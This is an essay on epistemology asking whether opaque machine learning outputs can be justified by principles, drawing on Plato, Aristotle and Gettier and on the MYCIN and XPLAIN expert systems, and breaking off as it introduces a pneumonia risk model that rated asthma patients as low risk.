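# Can the Outputs of Opaque Machine Learning Systems Be Justified by Principles?

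## What it means to justify a belief by principles

In the theory of knowledge, justification is what makes a belief more than a lucky guess, and philosophers disagree about what it requires. One of the oldest and most demanding views is that believers should be able to derive what they believe from principles. Principles are general statements, such as laws, causes or rules, that imply and explain particular truths. An astronomer who works out the date of an eclipse from the motions of the earth and the moon has principle-based justification for that date, while someone who copies the same date from an almanac does not.

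Machine learning systems are a new kind of hard case for this view. A machine learning system is a program that learns from examples how to answer, without anyone writing the rules. Such systems recognise faces, predict protein shapes, score loan applicants and prove theorems, and many of their answers are right. Most of these systems are also opaque, which means that their users cannot know or survey all the steps that matter to an output. If nobody put the principles of medicine or lending into such a system, and nobody can find them there afterwards, can anyone still justify its outputs by principles? If not, what do its users lose? The answers depend on what principles do for a belief, which philosophers in Athens were already discussing in the fourth century BCE.

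### The road to Larissa

Plato's *Meno* is a conversation between his teacher Socrates and Meno, a young visitor from Thessaly who asks whether virtue can be taught. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Plato* dates it to around 385 BCE. Late in the dialogue, Socrates withdraws their earlier agreement that only people with understanding can guide others well. Someone who knows the road to Larissa can lead travellers there, he says, but so can someone who has never been there and merely has the right opinion about which road it is. Meno objects that the one who knows will always succeed and the other only sometimes. Socrates replies that someone whose opinion is always right will always succeed too. Meno then asks why anyone values knowledge more than right opinion, and how the two differ.

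Socrates answers by comparing true opinions to the statues of Daedalus, a legendary craftsman, which ran away unless someone tied them down. A loose statue is not worth much, because its owner will not have it for long. True opinions likewise do good while they stay, but they slip out of the soul until their owner has fastened them "by the tie of the cause". The Greek word translated as "cause", *aitia*, is broader than the English word. In *Plato's Conception of Knowledge*, Wolfsdorf takes it to mean whatever is responsible for a thing's being as it is, which may be a physical cause, a purpose or a logical ground. Reasoning about the *aitia* explains why something is so.

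Socrates adds that the tie is the "recollection" they discussed earlier, referring to a geometry lesson he gave one of Meno's slaves. The boy has a square with sides of 2, so an area of 4, and must find the side of a square with twice the area. He tries 4, which gives an area of 16, and then 3, which gives 9. Socrates' questions then lead him to the diagonal. A diagonal cuts the original square into two equal triangles, and the square built on that diagonal contains four of these triangles, so its area is 8. Anyone who sees this has both the answer and the reason it is correct. As Wolfsdorf notes, Socrates does not yet credit the boy with knowledge, because the boy's grasp of the reasons is still incomplete.

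Plato's two examples do not fit together perfectly. A traveller who has walked to Larissa knows the way without any theory of why the road runs there. First-hand experience seems to set him apart from the well-informed stranger. The geometry lesson, by contrast, shows what it would be to tie a belief down by its cause.

The claim that opinions run away is doubtful if it means that people forget opinions faster than they forget what they know. On a better reading, which Wedgwood takes from Bernard Williams and builds on in *Plato's Theory of Knowledge*, new information or further thought can rationally undermine a mere opinion but not knowledge. The stranger with a correct hunch about the road will drop it when a confident local contradicts him. On Wedgwood's version, someone who knows a proposition still believes it in every situation that is relevantly like the actual one and in which the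 proposition is still true. The more situations count as relevantly alike, the stricter this condition is. In its strictest form, it requires that no possible evidence could shake the belief, and Wedgwood thinks Plato may have wanted that much. People could then know only what they can establish without the senses, and hardly anything in medicine or astronomy would qualify. A weaker version, which covers only the doubts that a believer might easily run into, is more useful for judging scientific claims.

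Plato also has Socrates concede that right opinion is no worse than knowledge for getting things done. Successful statesmen, Socrates says, have only right opinion, and so cannot make others as good as themselves. He compares them to diviners, who "say many things truly, but they know not what they say". The diviner is the closest thing in the dialogue to an opaque system, because he gives true answers without an account of why they are true.

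### Knowledge with an account

Plato returned to the subject in the *Theaetetus*, where Socrates uses the example of a jury to challenge the proposal that knowledge is simply true belief. A skilled speaker persuades jurors, in a short time, about a robbery they did not see. If they reach the correct verdict, they have a true belief but still do not know what happened. Socrates mentions both the lack of time and the lack of first-hand sight, and Myles Burnyeat thought that these two reasons clash, because if only an eyewitness can know, more time would not help. Nawar (2013), in *Knowledge and True Belief at Theaetetus 201a–c*, replies that Socrates requires an eyewitness only for certain facts. On Nawar's reading, the jurors lack knowledge because their belief is the speaker's achievement, and knowledge has to come from the knower's own capacities.

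Theaetetus then proposes that knowledge is true belief with an account (*logos* in Greek). Socrates tries out several meanings of the word. If an account is a statement in speech, nearly every believer has one. If it is a list of a thing's elements, a pupil who can write the letters of "Theaetetus" in the right order has an account of the name, but he does not know the name if he understands nothing about how letters make up syllables. The last meaning is a mark that sets a thing apart from all others, such as the sun's being the brightest body moving round the earth. But a person needs some such mark to have beliefs about the sun at all, so it cannot turn true belief into knowledge. If the person must *know* the mark, the definition is circular.

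The dialogue ends without a definition of knowledge, but Socrates never examines the version from the *Meno*, which requires an account of why the belief is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Plato on Knowledge in the Theaetetus* argues that it would be extraordinary for Plato to give up his own earlier view without mentioning it. The entry also takes the spelling example as a hint in that view's favour, since the pupil lacks the principles that lead from letters to names. The *Theaetetus* therefore neither refutes nor defends the demand for an account of why a belief is true.

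Scholars still argue over what kind of demand it was. Justifying a belief means giving grounds for holding it, which one can do without explaining why it is true. Wolfsdorf gives the example of an oracle. If the god at Delphi never lies, the oracle's announcement that Socrates is the wisest of the Greeks gives Socrates an excellent reason to believe it, but it doesn't explain why it is true, and he is baffled. Burnyeat held that Plato cared about understanding and not about justification, and Nawar reports that almost all the literature in English has followed him in stressing understanding. Some scholars would even translate *epistēmē*, the usual Greek word for knowledge, as "understanding". Schwab, in *Explanation in the Epistemology of the Meno*, argues that notions of justification have no place in reading the dialogue. On his account, Socrates wants people to see how a fact is grounded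 in the natures of the fundamental things in its domain.

Wolfsdorf takes a middle position, on which the reasoning about the triangles both shows the slave why the answer is right and gives him grounds for believing it. That seems correct for geometry, but it doesn't help with the oracle, where the grounds are excellent and the explanation is missing. A machine with a superb record and no stated reasons is much more like the oracle. Its record might go some way toward meeting Plato's requirement if he wanted justification in a looser sense, but no record of success, however long, would meet it at all if he wanted understanding.

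### Aristotle's planets

Plato's pupil Aristotle developed the idea into a theory of science. *Organon, The Posterior Analytics* defines scientific knowledge as knowing the necessary connection between a thing and its cause. Scientists display this knowledge in a demonstration, a deduction whose premises explain its conclusion. Since every premise might itself need a demonstration, the chain has to end at first principles, which people come to grasp through perception and experience rather than demonstration.

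A deduction can be sound without being a demonstration of this kind. In *Posterior Analytics*, Aristotle shows the difference with two arguments that use the same three terms.

| Argument for the fact | Argument for the reason why |
|---|---|
| The planets do not twinkle. | The planets are near. |
| What does not twinkle is near. | What is near does not twinkle. |
| So the planets are near. | So the planets do not twinkle. |

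Both arguments are valid, and Aristotle accepts all the premises. The left-hand argument proves that the planets are near, using an observation anybody can make on a clear night and a generalisation from experience. But it does not explain why they are near, since "it is not because they do not twinkle that they are near". The planets do not twinkle because they are near, and the right-hand argument follows that order. The two arguments differ in their middle term, which is the term that appears in both premises but not in the conclusion. The right-hand argument's middle term, nearness, explains its conclusion, while the left-hand argument's middle term, not twinkling, is only a symptom of what it proves.

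The reversal works here because each property implies the other. When this is not so, as is often the case, Aristotle says the more familiar symptom may prove the fact without giving the reason why. He also describes a way to detect false explanations. It is true that a wall is not an animal, but that is not the reason it does not breathe. If it were, being an animal should explain breathing, and Aristotle believed that some animals do not breathe.

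One person can even have the evidence that something is so while another has the account of why. Aristotle remarks that it is for the physician to know that circular wounds heal more slowly and for the geometer to know why. A physician who knows only the fact can still treat the patient, and the Empiricists, a school of ancient doctors, held that such experience was all medicine needed.

Aristotle's example of the planets also shows, though he did not intend it to, that an explanation can seem like the most secure part of what someone knows and still be the first part to fail. In *On the Heavens*, he argues that nearness prevents twinkling because the eye sends out a visual ray, which reaches the planets at full strength but is weak and quivering by the time it reaches the stars. No such ray exists. Stars twinkle because moving air bends their light, and planets look steadier because they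 appear as small discs, across which the flickering averages out. The inference from steady light to nearness survived this change of theory, but Aristotle's explanation for it did not.

### Three questions about one output

Aristotle distinguishes the question of whether something is true from the question of why it is true. A machine's output raises a third question, why the system produced it, and people easily mistake an answer to one of these questions for an answer to another.

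Suppose an engineer trains a program on photographs of the night sky in which astronomers have marked each bright point as near or distant. Shown Jupiter, the program answers "near". To check whether that is true, astronomers can measure the distance or see how often the program has been right about other bodies. Explaining why it is true takes a domain principle, meaning one about the subject matter, which here would concern how Jupiter and the earth circle the same star. Why the program gave that answer is a different question. It may have responded to the steadiness of the light, or to Jupiter's position, since the planets keep to a narrow band of the sky. A program that answered "near" for every bright point in that band would get all the planets right, but it would be wrong about Regulus, a star in the band that is about 79 light years away.

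A complete report of how the program uses the band would answer the last question but would not explain why Jupiter is near. It would help with the question of truth by showing that the program's good record is weaker evidence than it seemed. Conversely, an astronomer's explanation of Jupiter's orbit may be correct and have nothing to do with what happened inside the program.

### Justified true belief

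Modern philosophers have mostly argued about a formula that leaves explanation out. Gettier (1963), in *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?*, sets it down in order to attack it. Someone knows a proposition exactly when three conditions are met:

1. the proposition is true;
2. the person believes it;
3. the person has a justification for believing it.

The third condition does not mention a cause. Any strong evidence will do, whether from testimony, counting or past experience. In a footnote, Gettier suggests that Plato considered a similar definition in the *Theaetetus* and perhaps accepted one in the *Meno*. Verhaegh (2025), in *Justified True Belief*, shows that this reading of Plato was new. In the first half of the twentieth century, English-speaking philosophers generally took knowing and believing to be different mental acts, and they cited Plato as their authority. The search for a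 definition with necessary and sufficient conditions grew out of British debates of the 1940s and 1950s, with A. J. Ayer at the centre, and interpretations of Plato began to shift to match only from the mid-1950s. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* calls it "a bit of a convenient fiction" that this "traditional" analysis was ever widely accepted.

Gettier assumes in his attack that evidence can justify a false belief, and that someone who is justified in believing one thing is also justified in believing whatever they correctly deduce from it. In his example, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The company's president has assured Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. But Smith will get the job, and he also happens to have ten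 coins in his pocket. His belief is true and he has strong evidence for it, yet he does not know it.

Smith lacks knowledge because his evidence has no connection with what makes his belief true. Gettier points out that the coins in Smith's own pocket make the belief true, while Smith relied on the coins in Jones's. If knowledge required an account of why the belief is true, Smith would not count as knowing. But this requirement is too strong for knowledge in general. A man who counts ten coins in his pocket knows that there are ten, even if he has no idea why. The requirement is more plausible in science, medicine or law, where people want to apply a finding to new cases or defend it to others.

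Philosophers also disagree about whether believers need access to what justifies their beliefs. Internalists hold that they do, and Wolfsdorf defines internalist justification as directly available to the subject. Externalists hold that a belief can be justified by facts the believer knows nothing about. On the best-known externalist view, reliabilism, a belief is justified if the process that produced it mostly yields true beliefs. For example, a fisherman might be nearly always right about tomorrow's weather but unable to say what he bases his predictions on. A reliabilist can grant that he is justified in expecting rain, but an internalist will require him to be aware of some reason, even if it is only his own record.

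The *Meno* requires more than most internalists do, because the believer must have reasons that explain why the belief is true. A doctor who can cite a diagnostic program's long record of success has an accessible reason to trust its next output. This may well satisfy an internalist, but it would not satisfy Plato, because the program's success does not explain why the patient is ill.

### How a network learns, and what makes it opaque

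Most current machine learning systems are neural networks, which perform a long series of simple calculations. A network takes in numbers, such as the brightness of every dot in a photograph, multiplies them by other numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes the sums through a simple fixed function. Each layer of the network repeats this process with the numbers from the layer before, and the last layer gives the answer. The weights start out random, so the first answers are worthless. To train the network, engineers run it on examples for which they have the right answers. A training program measures how far off each answer is and changes every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error.

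The smallest possible network has a single weight *w* and outputs *w* times its input *x*. Let *w* start at 1, and let the training example be *x* = 2 with the correct output 6. The network outputs 2. Measured as the squared difference, (*wx* − 6)², the error is 16. Its slope with respect to *w* is 2*x*(*wx* − 6) = −16, so the error falls as *w* rises. The training program subtracts a small fraction of the slope, say 0.05 of it, from *w*, which makes the new weight 1 − 0.05 × (−16) = 1.8. The network now outputs 3.6, and the error is down to 5.76. After more rounds, *w* approaches 3.

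In this toy case, anyone can see from the result that the rule is to multiply the input by three. Large networks have billions of weights, which the training program adjusts together, and whatever a network has learned about faces or illnesses is spread across them. Language models, the networks behind chatbots, are first trained the same way, with the next word of a text as the right answer. The engineers know the rule for changing the weights, but that is a principle about the program. It stays the same whether the examples are X-rays or loan applications, so it cannot explain why a particular diagnosis is correct.

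The philosopher Paul Humphreys gave the standard definitions of opacity, with computer simulations in mind, in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (2008). A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not know all of its epistemically relevant elements at that time. It is *essentially* epistemically opaque to that person if the person's nature makes it impossible to know them all. Which elements are relevant depends on the process and on the person. For example, one mathematician may need to see a step in a proof that another finds too trivial to write down.

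Study may remove ordinary opacity, but not essential opacity. Even in an essentially opaque network, an engineer can look up any single weight and check any single multiplication, but cannot check the whole computation. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, make this more precise by treating the relevant elements as the steps of a justification, which a person must be able both to access and to survey, meaning to check them all in a finite time. Someone who knows the circuits of a computer can do this for a program that only prints a greeting. No human can do it for most scientific computing, because human time and mental capacity are limited, though logic alone does not rule it out. Durán and Formanek deny that this makes the results unjustified, and they look for the grounds in evidence of reliability from outside the computation.

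Simulations and trained networks differ in whether they start from domain principles. A weather simulation starts from equations that physicists wrote, and only its computation is beyond what a person can survey. With a typical trained network, nobody can survey the computation, and nobody supplied the equations either. A person who had memorised every weight would still lack the principles, like the pupil who can write out the letters of "Theaetetus" but does not know how letters make a syllable.

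### Five jobs for a principle

Plato and Aristotle wanted principles for several purposes, which they seldom distinguished. Distinguishing them is useful because something other than a principle might serve one purpose well and another not at all.

According to Socrates, principles make a belief stable. A person who understands why the square built on a diagonal has twice the area of the original square has a good reason to keep believing it when somebody confidently denies it. A long record of success can also make a belief more stable, though it gives less guidance when a particular output looks wrong. A false principle can make a false belief just as stable, so stability is worth having only if the principle is sound.

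Principles also let us extend a belief to new cases. The slave who has merely memorised the answer for a square with sides of 2 cannot double a square with sides of 5, while one who understands the triangles can double any square. A principle often also shows where it stops applying. The argument about triangles is about squares, so we cannot assume it holds for circles. The corresponding test for a machine is how it performs on cases unlike its training examples, and whether its users can tell beforehand which cases those are.

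Stating a principle also helps people find errors. Aristotle could fault the explanation about the wall without examining any walls, because it implied something about animals that he took to be false. If someone had written down the imaginary sky program's rule, that whatever shines inside the band is near, any astronomer would have objected before the program was applied to Regulus. Without a stated rule, people mostly have to wait for mistakes or look for them case by case.

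Finding an error is often an expert's task, but contesting a decision falls to the person it affects. Socrates tells Meno that if a quarrelsome questioner disliked his answer, he would reply, "it is your job to take hold of the argument and refute it". The questioner can do this only if there is an argument to refute. An applicant who learns that the bank turned her down because her income is under a certain limit can show that the bank has the wrong figure or argue that the limit is unreasonable. If she has only a score, she can say little more than that she disagrees.

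The remaining job of principles is to give understanding, which people want even when it has no practical use. Aristotle says that if we were standing on the moon during an eclipse, we would not have to ask whether there was one or why, because we would see the earth blocking the light. From the ground, we can know that an eclipse is happening without knowing why. Someone with an almanac that had never missed an eclipse would know exactly when the moon will go dark, but would still want to know the reason.

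## Expert systems: programs that were given explicit rules

The outputs of expert systems should be the easiest to justify by principles, because people wrote principles into these programs. Researchers built them mostly in the 1970s and 1980s by questioning specialists and turning the answers into explicit rules, which anyone with enough time could read. If readable rules are enough for principle-based justification, their outputs could be justified this way.

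The classic example is MYCIN, which a team at Stanford wrote in the 1970s to advise physicians on serious infections. Shortliffe's *Details of the Consultation System* breaks its task into four decisions: whether any organism is causing significant disease, what that organism probably is, which drugs might work against it, and which of those drugs is best. The physician answered questions at a terminal, and the program then printed a recommendation.

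### How MYCIN reached a conclusion

The original MYCIN had 200 rules, and by 1978 it had almost 500. Each rule links conditions to a conclusion. Rule 037, for instance, concerns bacteria that are rod-shaped and gram-negative, meaning they do not hold the purple dye of a standard laboratory stain. If such an organism meets certain other conditions, the rule assigns it to the Enterobacteriaceae, the family that includes *E. coli*.

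MYCIN worked backwards from its goal. When it needed the identity of an organism, it collected every rule that could conclude something about identity and checked their conditions one by one. A condition that it could not yet settle became a new goal, with its own set of rules to try. When the search reached a fact that only the physician could supply, the program displayed a question. If one condition of a rule failed, MYCIN dropped the rule and skipped any remaining questions that only that rule required.

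Few medical rules hold without exception, so the specialists gave each one a *certainty factor*, a number between −1 and 1. A value of 1 means that the conclusion is definitely true and −1 that it is definitely false, while 0 means that there is no evidence or that the evidence balances out. The program stored a certainty factor with every fact about the patient too, and it combined these numbers as follows:

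- When a rule had several conditions, MYCIN took the lowest certainty among them. The rule failed if any condition scored 0.2 or less.
- It multiplied that lowest value by the rule's own certainty factor to get the certainty of the conclusion.
- If two rules supported the same conclusion with certainties X and Y, the combined certainty was X + Y(1 − X).

Scott, Clancey and colleagues, in *Methods for Generating Explanations*, print a consultation in which Rule 037 uses a conclusion from Rule 027. Rule 027 has concluded, with certainty 0.8, that an unknown organism can live with or without oxygen. In the printed version of Rule 037, if an organism is gram-negative, is rod-shaped, can live with or without oxygen and did not infect the patient in hospital, then it belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, with certainty 0.8. Suppose the physician is sure about the stain and the shape, and answers that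 the infection began outside the hospital. The four conditions then have certainties of 1, 1, 0.8 and 1. Multiplying the lowest of these, 0.8, by the rule's own certainty of 0.8 gives a certainty of 0.64 for the conclusion.

Physicians could also rate their certainty about a finding from −10 to 10. If a physician rated the rod shape 6, it would become the weakest condition, at 0.6, and the certainty of the conclusion would drop to 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. If instead another rule supported the same family with certainty 0.5, the original 0.64 would rise to 0.64 + 0.5 × 0.36 = 0.82.

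Once MYCIN had a short list of likely organisms, it chose drugs to treat them. For each organism, a rule listed the drugs that might work and how likely each was to work, based on laboratory tests on samples from Stanford Hospital. Against *Pseudomonas*, gentamicin and two other drugs scored 0.96 and carbenicillin 0.65. MYCIN picked a leading candidate, checked it for contraindications (reasons not to give a drug to a particular patient), and tried to cover several organisms with one drug. The scores are good evidence that gentamicin usually works, but they don't show why.

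### What "why" and "how" could retrieve

MYCIN could also give limited explanations of its reasoning. In the consultation above, when the program prompted the physician to enter whether the patient had caught the infection in hospital, the physician typed WHY. MYCIN printed Rule 037 in English, with the conditions it had already established, the one still open and the conclusion that would follow. A second WHY moved up the chain to the rule that needed the organism's family to find its identity. The physician could also move down the chain by typing HOW. For the finding that the organism could live with or without oxygen, MYCIN cited Rule 027. For the stain, it printed "You said so", meaning that the physician had entered the result.

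As Scott and colleagues describe, the program kept a tree of the goals it had pursued and the rules it had tried. The rules used only about 60 kinds of component, each with a template for translating it into English. The program could therefore explain its outputs faithfully, meaning that its explanations reported what actually produced them. Users of large neural networks generally lack such explanations.

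But a faithful explanation of why a system gave an answer need not explain why the answer is true. In *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an edited version of a 1983 article, Clancey points out that MYCIN could answer "why" questions only in a narrow sense. It looked up the rule that used a piece of information and the goal that the rule served, but it could not tell a physician why the rule itself was right. Some of its behavior had no medical reason. For example, it might consider bacterial meningitis before viral meningitis only because someone had typed in the rules in that order.

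### The rule against tetracycline

Clancey ran into this problem while building GUIDON, a program meant to teach medical students from MYCIN's rules, but he had noticed it much earlier. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) recalls joining the project in January 1975 and writing an essay that April about why one simple rule was so hard to understand. The rule concerns an antibiotic: "If the patient is less than 8 years old, don't prescribe tetracycline."

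MYCIN could apply this rule and cite it. The reason for it, however, was nowhere in the program. Clancey sets out the missing steps:

1. A young child takes tetracycline.
2. The drug binds to growing bone, a process called chelation.
3. The child's teeth become discoloured.
4. Discoloured teeth are an undesirable change in the body.
5. So the physician should not give the drug.

Biology explains only why the teeth become discoloured. The rule depends just as much on the judgement that discoloured teeth are worth avoiding, which is about how people want to look.

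A physician needs these steps because the rule should sometimes be broken. Suppose a six-year-old has an infection that may be fatal, and tetracycline is the drug most likely to cure it. A physician who knows only the rule will withhold the drug, but one who knows that the rule exists to protect children's teeth will probably prescribe it to save the child's life. If the reason were instead that tetracycline stops children's hearts, the same rule would have almost no exceptions, so a physician can't tell from the wording alone how strictly to follow it.

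Even the age in the rule is hard to interpret without the reason. Clancey's 1983 article gives it as 8, and the 1993 retrospective as 7. A reader who has only the rule cannot tell which figure is right or whether a year's difference matters, but one who knows about the teeth would know to look up when children's permanent teeth finish forming.

New situations raise the same difficulty. Clancey describes how freak winds once carried the fungus *Coccidioides* from the San Joaquin Valley, where it lives, to the San Francisco Bay Area, where it caused meningitis in people who had not been to the valley. By the usual rules, these patients should not have had the disease. Physicians could make sense of the cases because they knew that exposure to the fungus causes the infection, and these patients had been exposed without traveling. One reason Plato and Aristotle wanted principles was to extend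 beliefs to new cases, and MYCIN's rules could not do that here.

MYCIN's rules sometimes omitted reasons that specialists knew. Wallis and Shortliffe give the example of a rule that recommends carbenicillin together with an aminoglycoside, another type of antibiotic, without mentioning that the two drugs strengthen each other against serious *Pseudomonas* infections. Experts know this, but a novice may need to be told. For other rules, the specialists had no justification ready to give, so none was lost when the rules were written down. Clancey found that physicians were very often unable to explain why rules they believed and followed were correct. When they did offer a reason, they gave it so slowly and tentatively that they could hardly have been reciting steps they normally went through. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus went further and denied that experts follow rules at all.

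Some of the reasons they did give were false. Medical teachers had long told students to think of bacteria "eating glucose" to help them remember that low glucose in the fluid around the brain is a sign of bacterial meningitis. According to Clancey, biological research has discredited this explanation, but the sign is still useful and the story still helps people remember it. Aristotle's account of why planets do not twinkle failed in the same way.

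Clancey concludes that principles are useful for summarising an argument, or for falling back on when a case stops making sense, but "they don't drive the process of medical reasoning". This counts against the old requirement, at least as a description of how good physicians work. A student who tried to reason from the mechanism of disease every time would be slow and often stuck, because many steps in the mechanism leave no trace that anyone can check. For instance, physicians often use the diagnosis to work out how a bacterium entered the body, rather than the reverse. Clancey's conclusion is a good reason not to build a diagnostic program entirely out of causal principles, but a weaker reason to doubt that principles justify a diagnosis. People can find an answer by habit and justify it afterwards, and Clancey notes that physicians do use causal arguments to check that a finished diagnosis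 fits the facts.

### Numbers inside the rules

The certainty factors are the part of MYCIN that most resembles a trained network, and they proved hard to interpret. Under one rule, if a patient with bacterial meningitis is taking corticosteroids and only circumstantial evidence is available, the cause may be *E. coli*, with certainty 0.4, or *Klebsiella*, with certainty 0.2. Steroids weaken the immune response, which lets organisms that normally live harmlessly in the body cause an infection. This is a good causal reason to suspect these bacteria, but the number 0.4 cannot be derived from it.

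Clancey reports that the certainty factors in MYCIN's causal rules generally mixed a judgement of probability with a judgement of costs and benefits. A high value could mean that a bacterium was likely, or that it was too dangerous to leave untreated even if it was unlikely, and the number alone did not show which. A physician who disagreed with the value would need to know, because they could challenge a claim about likelihood with hospital records but would need an argument about acceptable risk to challenge a claim about danger.

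The arithmetic was also doubtful. *Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors* (1985) showed that the original definition of a certainty factor was inconsistent with the functions MYCIN used to combine them. In *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks*, Heckerman and Shortliffe later described the method's limitations and recommended belief networks, which represent uncertain connections similarly but follow probability theory.

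A rule can be as unexplained as a weight in a neural network, in that it turns inputs into an output without recording its author's reasons. But people can read a rule. A paediatrician who disagrees with the tetracycline rule knows exactly what to disagree with, whereas nobody can look at one weight among billions and judge it to be bad medicine. Readable rules therefore do part of what principles do, because they let people look for errors and contest decisions. Yet being able to read a rule is not always enough to revise it. MYCIN had a rule that turned the protein level in a patient's spinal fluid into a table of certainties for four types of meningitis, and Clancey remarks that a physician new to the program could hardly modify that table without first learning why it was correct.

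### XPLAIN and the reasons behind a dose

William Swartout tried to build the missing reasons into a program. His test case was a program for prescribing digitalis, a drug that strengthens and steadies the heartbeat. An effective dose is close to a toxic one, and some patients are unusually sensitive to the drug. A group at MIT had already written a Digitalis Therapy Advisor that lowered the dose for such patients. Like MYCIN, it could describe its own steps. If a user asked why it was asking for the blood calcium level, it replied that it was trying to begin therapy, that this involved checking for sensitivities, and that it was now checking for sensitivity due to calcium.

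In informal trials in 1979, medical students and other trainees asked for more than this. One asked why the program recommended temporarily reducing the dose. Swartout himself had to explain that the patient was about to have surgery, which can increase sensitivity to digitalis.

Swartout (1983), in *XPLAIN*, compares a program like the old adviser to a cook who follows a recipe and bakes a good cake without knowing what the baking powder is for. The adviser lacked justification, which Swartout defines as an explanation of why the system's actions make sense "in terms of principles of the domain". The ethicist Alex John London later took up this definition in writing about opaque medical AI. The definition is close to what Plato and Aristotle wanted, except that it applies to actions as well as beliefs.

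The programmers of the old adviser knew why high calcium mattered, but the code did not need to contain that knowledge to run. Swartout solved this by having a second program write the adviser and record its reasons. He called the whole system XPLAIN, and it started from two bodies of knowledge.

One was a *domain model*, a network of causes and effects. In this network, too much digitalis, low potassium and high calcium each increase the heart's automaticity, which is the tendency of parts of the heart other than its normal pacemaker to set the beat. Increased automaticity can in turn lead to ventricular fibrillation, a dangerous disturbance of the heart's rhythm. The model contained no advice. Swartout likens it to what medical students learn from lectures in their first two years.

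The other body of knowledge consisted of general methods for treating patients, which students pick up later by watching experienced doctors. Swartout calls these methods "domain principles", although it was the causal statements in the domain model that did most of the explaining. The method for avoiding an overdose had three parts:

- a goal, which was to anticipate the toxic effects of a drug;
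- a pattern to look for in the domain model, namely a finding about the patient that causes some dangerous change which too much of the drug also causes;
- an instruction to reduce the dose if the patient has that finding and otherwise to leave it alone.

XPLAIN's program writer started with the goal of administering digitalis and broke it into smaller goals, one of which was to anticipate toxicity. For that goal it used a general method that mentions neither digitalis nor potassium, and it searched the domain model for anything that fit the method's pattern. Low potassium and high calcium both fit because, like digitalis, they increase automaticity. For each match, the program writer filled in the method's blanks to produce a specific instruction, such as reducing the dose of digitalis if potassium is low. It continued until every goal had become an operation that a computer can carry out.

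The writer also had to determine what to do if a patient had both problems. Reducing the dose twice makes sense only if neither problem causes the other and their effects add together. The writer checked both conditions against the domain model, then placed the reductions one after the other. It also required each reduction to multiply the dose by a number below 1, because repeated subtraction might have produced a negative dose. In one of Swartout's examples, high calcium reduces a dose of 0.25 to 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20. If the patient also had low potassium, and the same factor applied, the dose would fall to 0.16.

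XPLAIN kept the whole derivation, from the most general goal down to the arithmetic, and used it to answer questions. When a physician asked why the adviser requested the patient's potassium level, XPLAIN replied that low potassium and digitalis both increase automaticity, which may lead to ventricular fibrillation, so the adviser lowers the dose when potassium is low. This answer has the form of Aristotle's argument for the reason why, with automaticity as the middle term that explains the conclusion.

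The need to state causes also exposed a mistake in the old adviser, which treated myxedema, a disease of an underactive thyroid, as one more sensitivity to digitalis and multiplied the dose by 0.67. When Swartout tried to fit this rule into the new system, myxedema failed the test that its effects should add to those of the other conditions. A search of the medical literature showed that myxedema slows the removal of digitalis through the kidneys, so the drug builds up in the body, but does not make the heart more sensitive to it. The adviser should have accounted for the disease when calculating how fast the patient excretes the drug. Because the old rule changed the dose in the right direction, by lowering it, a doctor watching the output might never have noticed the error.

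### Did the machine justify anything?

A sceptic could reply that XPLAIN only repeated what Swartout and his medical advisers had put into it. It had no evidence that low potassium affects the heart. If they had reversed the arrow in the domain model, the program would have explained a harmful dose just as fluently. On this view its answers are testimony, and a physician who accepts them is like Plato's jurors, who owe their true belief to the speaker.

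This is true of the premises but not of the derivation. Swartout contrasts XPLAIN with programs that store a ready-made English sentence for each expected question. Such sentences only relay what a programmer wrote, and they may not describe what the program does, since a programmer can change the code without changing the text. XPLAIN's automatic program writer derived the instruction about potassium from a general method and a causal fact, and XPLAIN answered "why?" by reporting that derivation. Nobody had to write the instruction or its explanation by hand. With a new domain model, the same method could have produced instructions for a different drug and the reasons for them.

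It also matters whose belief is being justified. An argument can justify a belief for someone who understands it, no matter who wrote it, as a textbook proof does. A cardiologist who read XPLAIN's answer got premises she could compare with her own knowledge. If she accepted them, she had a principle-based justification for lowering the dose that did not depend on trusting the program. A physician reading MYCIN's tetracycline rule had no such argument. He might still have had good evidence that the advice was sound, since specialists had written the rules and Clancey grants that the program performed well, but that evidence would not explain why it was sound.

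So the authors justified the premises, XPLAIN carried out the derivation, and the physician could adopt both. The derivation explained why high calcium calls for less digitalis, but not why the dose should fall by exactly a fifth. XPLAIN asked the developer for such numbers, so the reasons for them remained outside the program. In Swartout's examples, the old adviser multiplies the dose by 0.75 when calcium is above 10, and the new one multiplies it by 0.8 when calcium is above 11. Nothing in the domain model accounts for the difference.

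In the 1970s, Clancey and the rest of the MYCIN team thought of the explanation of a rule as an objective record of why the rule was correct. In the 1993 retrospective, Clancey instead calls it a "post-hoc design rationale", which helps later readers improve the rule and understand why someone wrote it, but does not prove it correct. That description seems too weak for XPLAIN, which generated code from the reasons. It fits MYCIN well, because Clancey and his colleagues had to reconstruct the reasons for its rules in many hours of conversation with the people who had written them.

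XPLAIN's approach also depends on somebody knowing the causes. It suited digitalis because cardiologists could explain how the drug, potassium and calcium act on the heart. According to Clancey, most of MYCIN's causal rules dealt with medical complications that were hard to explain in terms of anatomy and physiology. Physicians knew that one condition leads to another, but often not how. A domain model could record this link, but a physician who asked for the reason behind it would learn only that patients with the first condition had often developed the second.

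## A pneumonia model that rated asthma patients as low risk

MYCIN's rules came from specialists. In the 1990s, a research group centred on Pittsburgh used programs to find rules in patients' records instead. The group included Bruce Buchanan, one of the leaders of the MYCIN project. One of the group's programs found that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than those without it. This was true of the patients in the records, but a hospital that relied on it to decide whom to send home would have put people with asthma in serious danger.

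### Eight models and 14,199 patients

Doctors who diagnose pneumonia have to decide whether to admit the patient. *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005) cites estimates that 4.1 million Americans a year had the disease, about 1.2 million of them were hospitalized, and an inpatient cost 18 to 28 times as much to treat as an outpatient. A model that identified patients who would do well without being admitted could save money and spare those patients a hospital stay.

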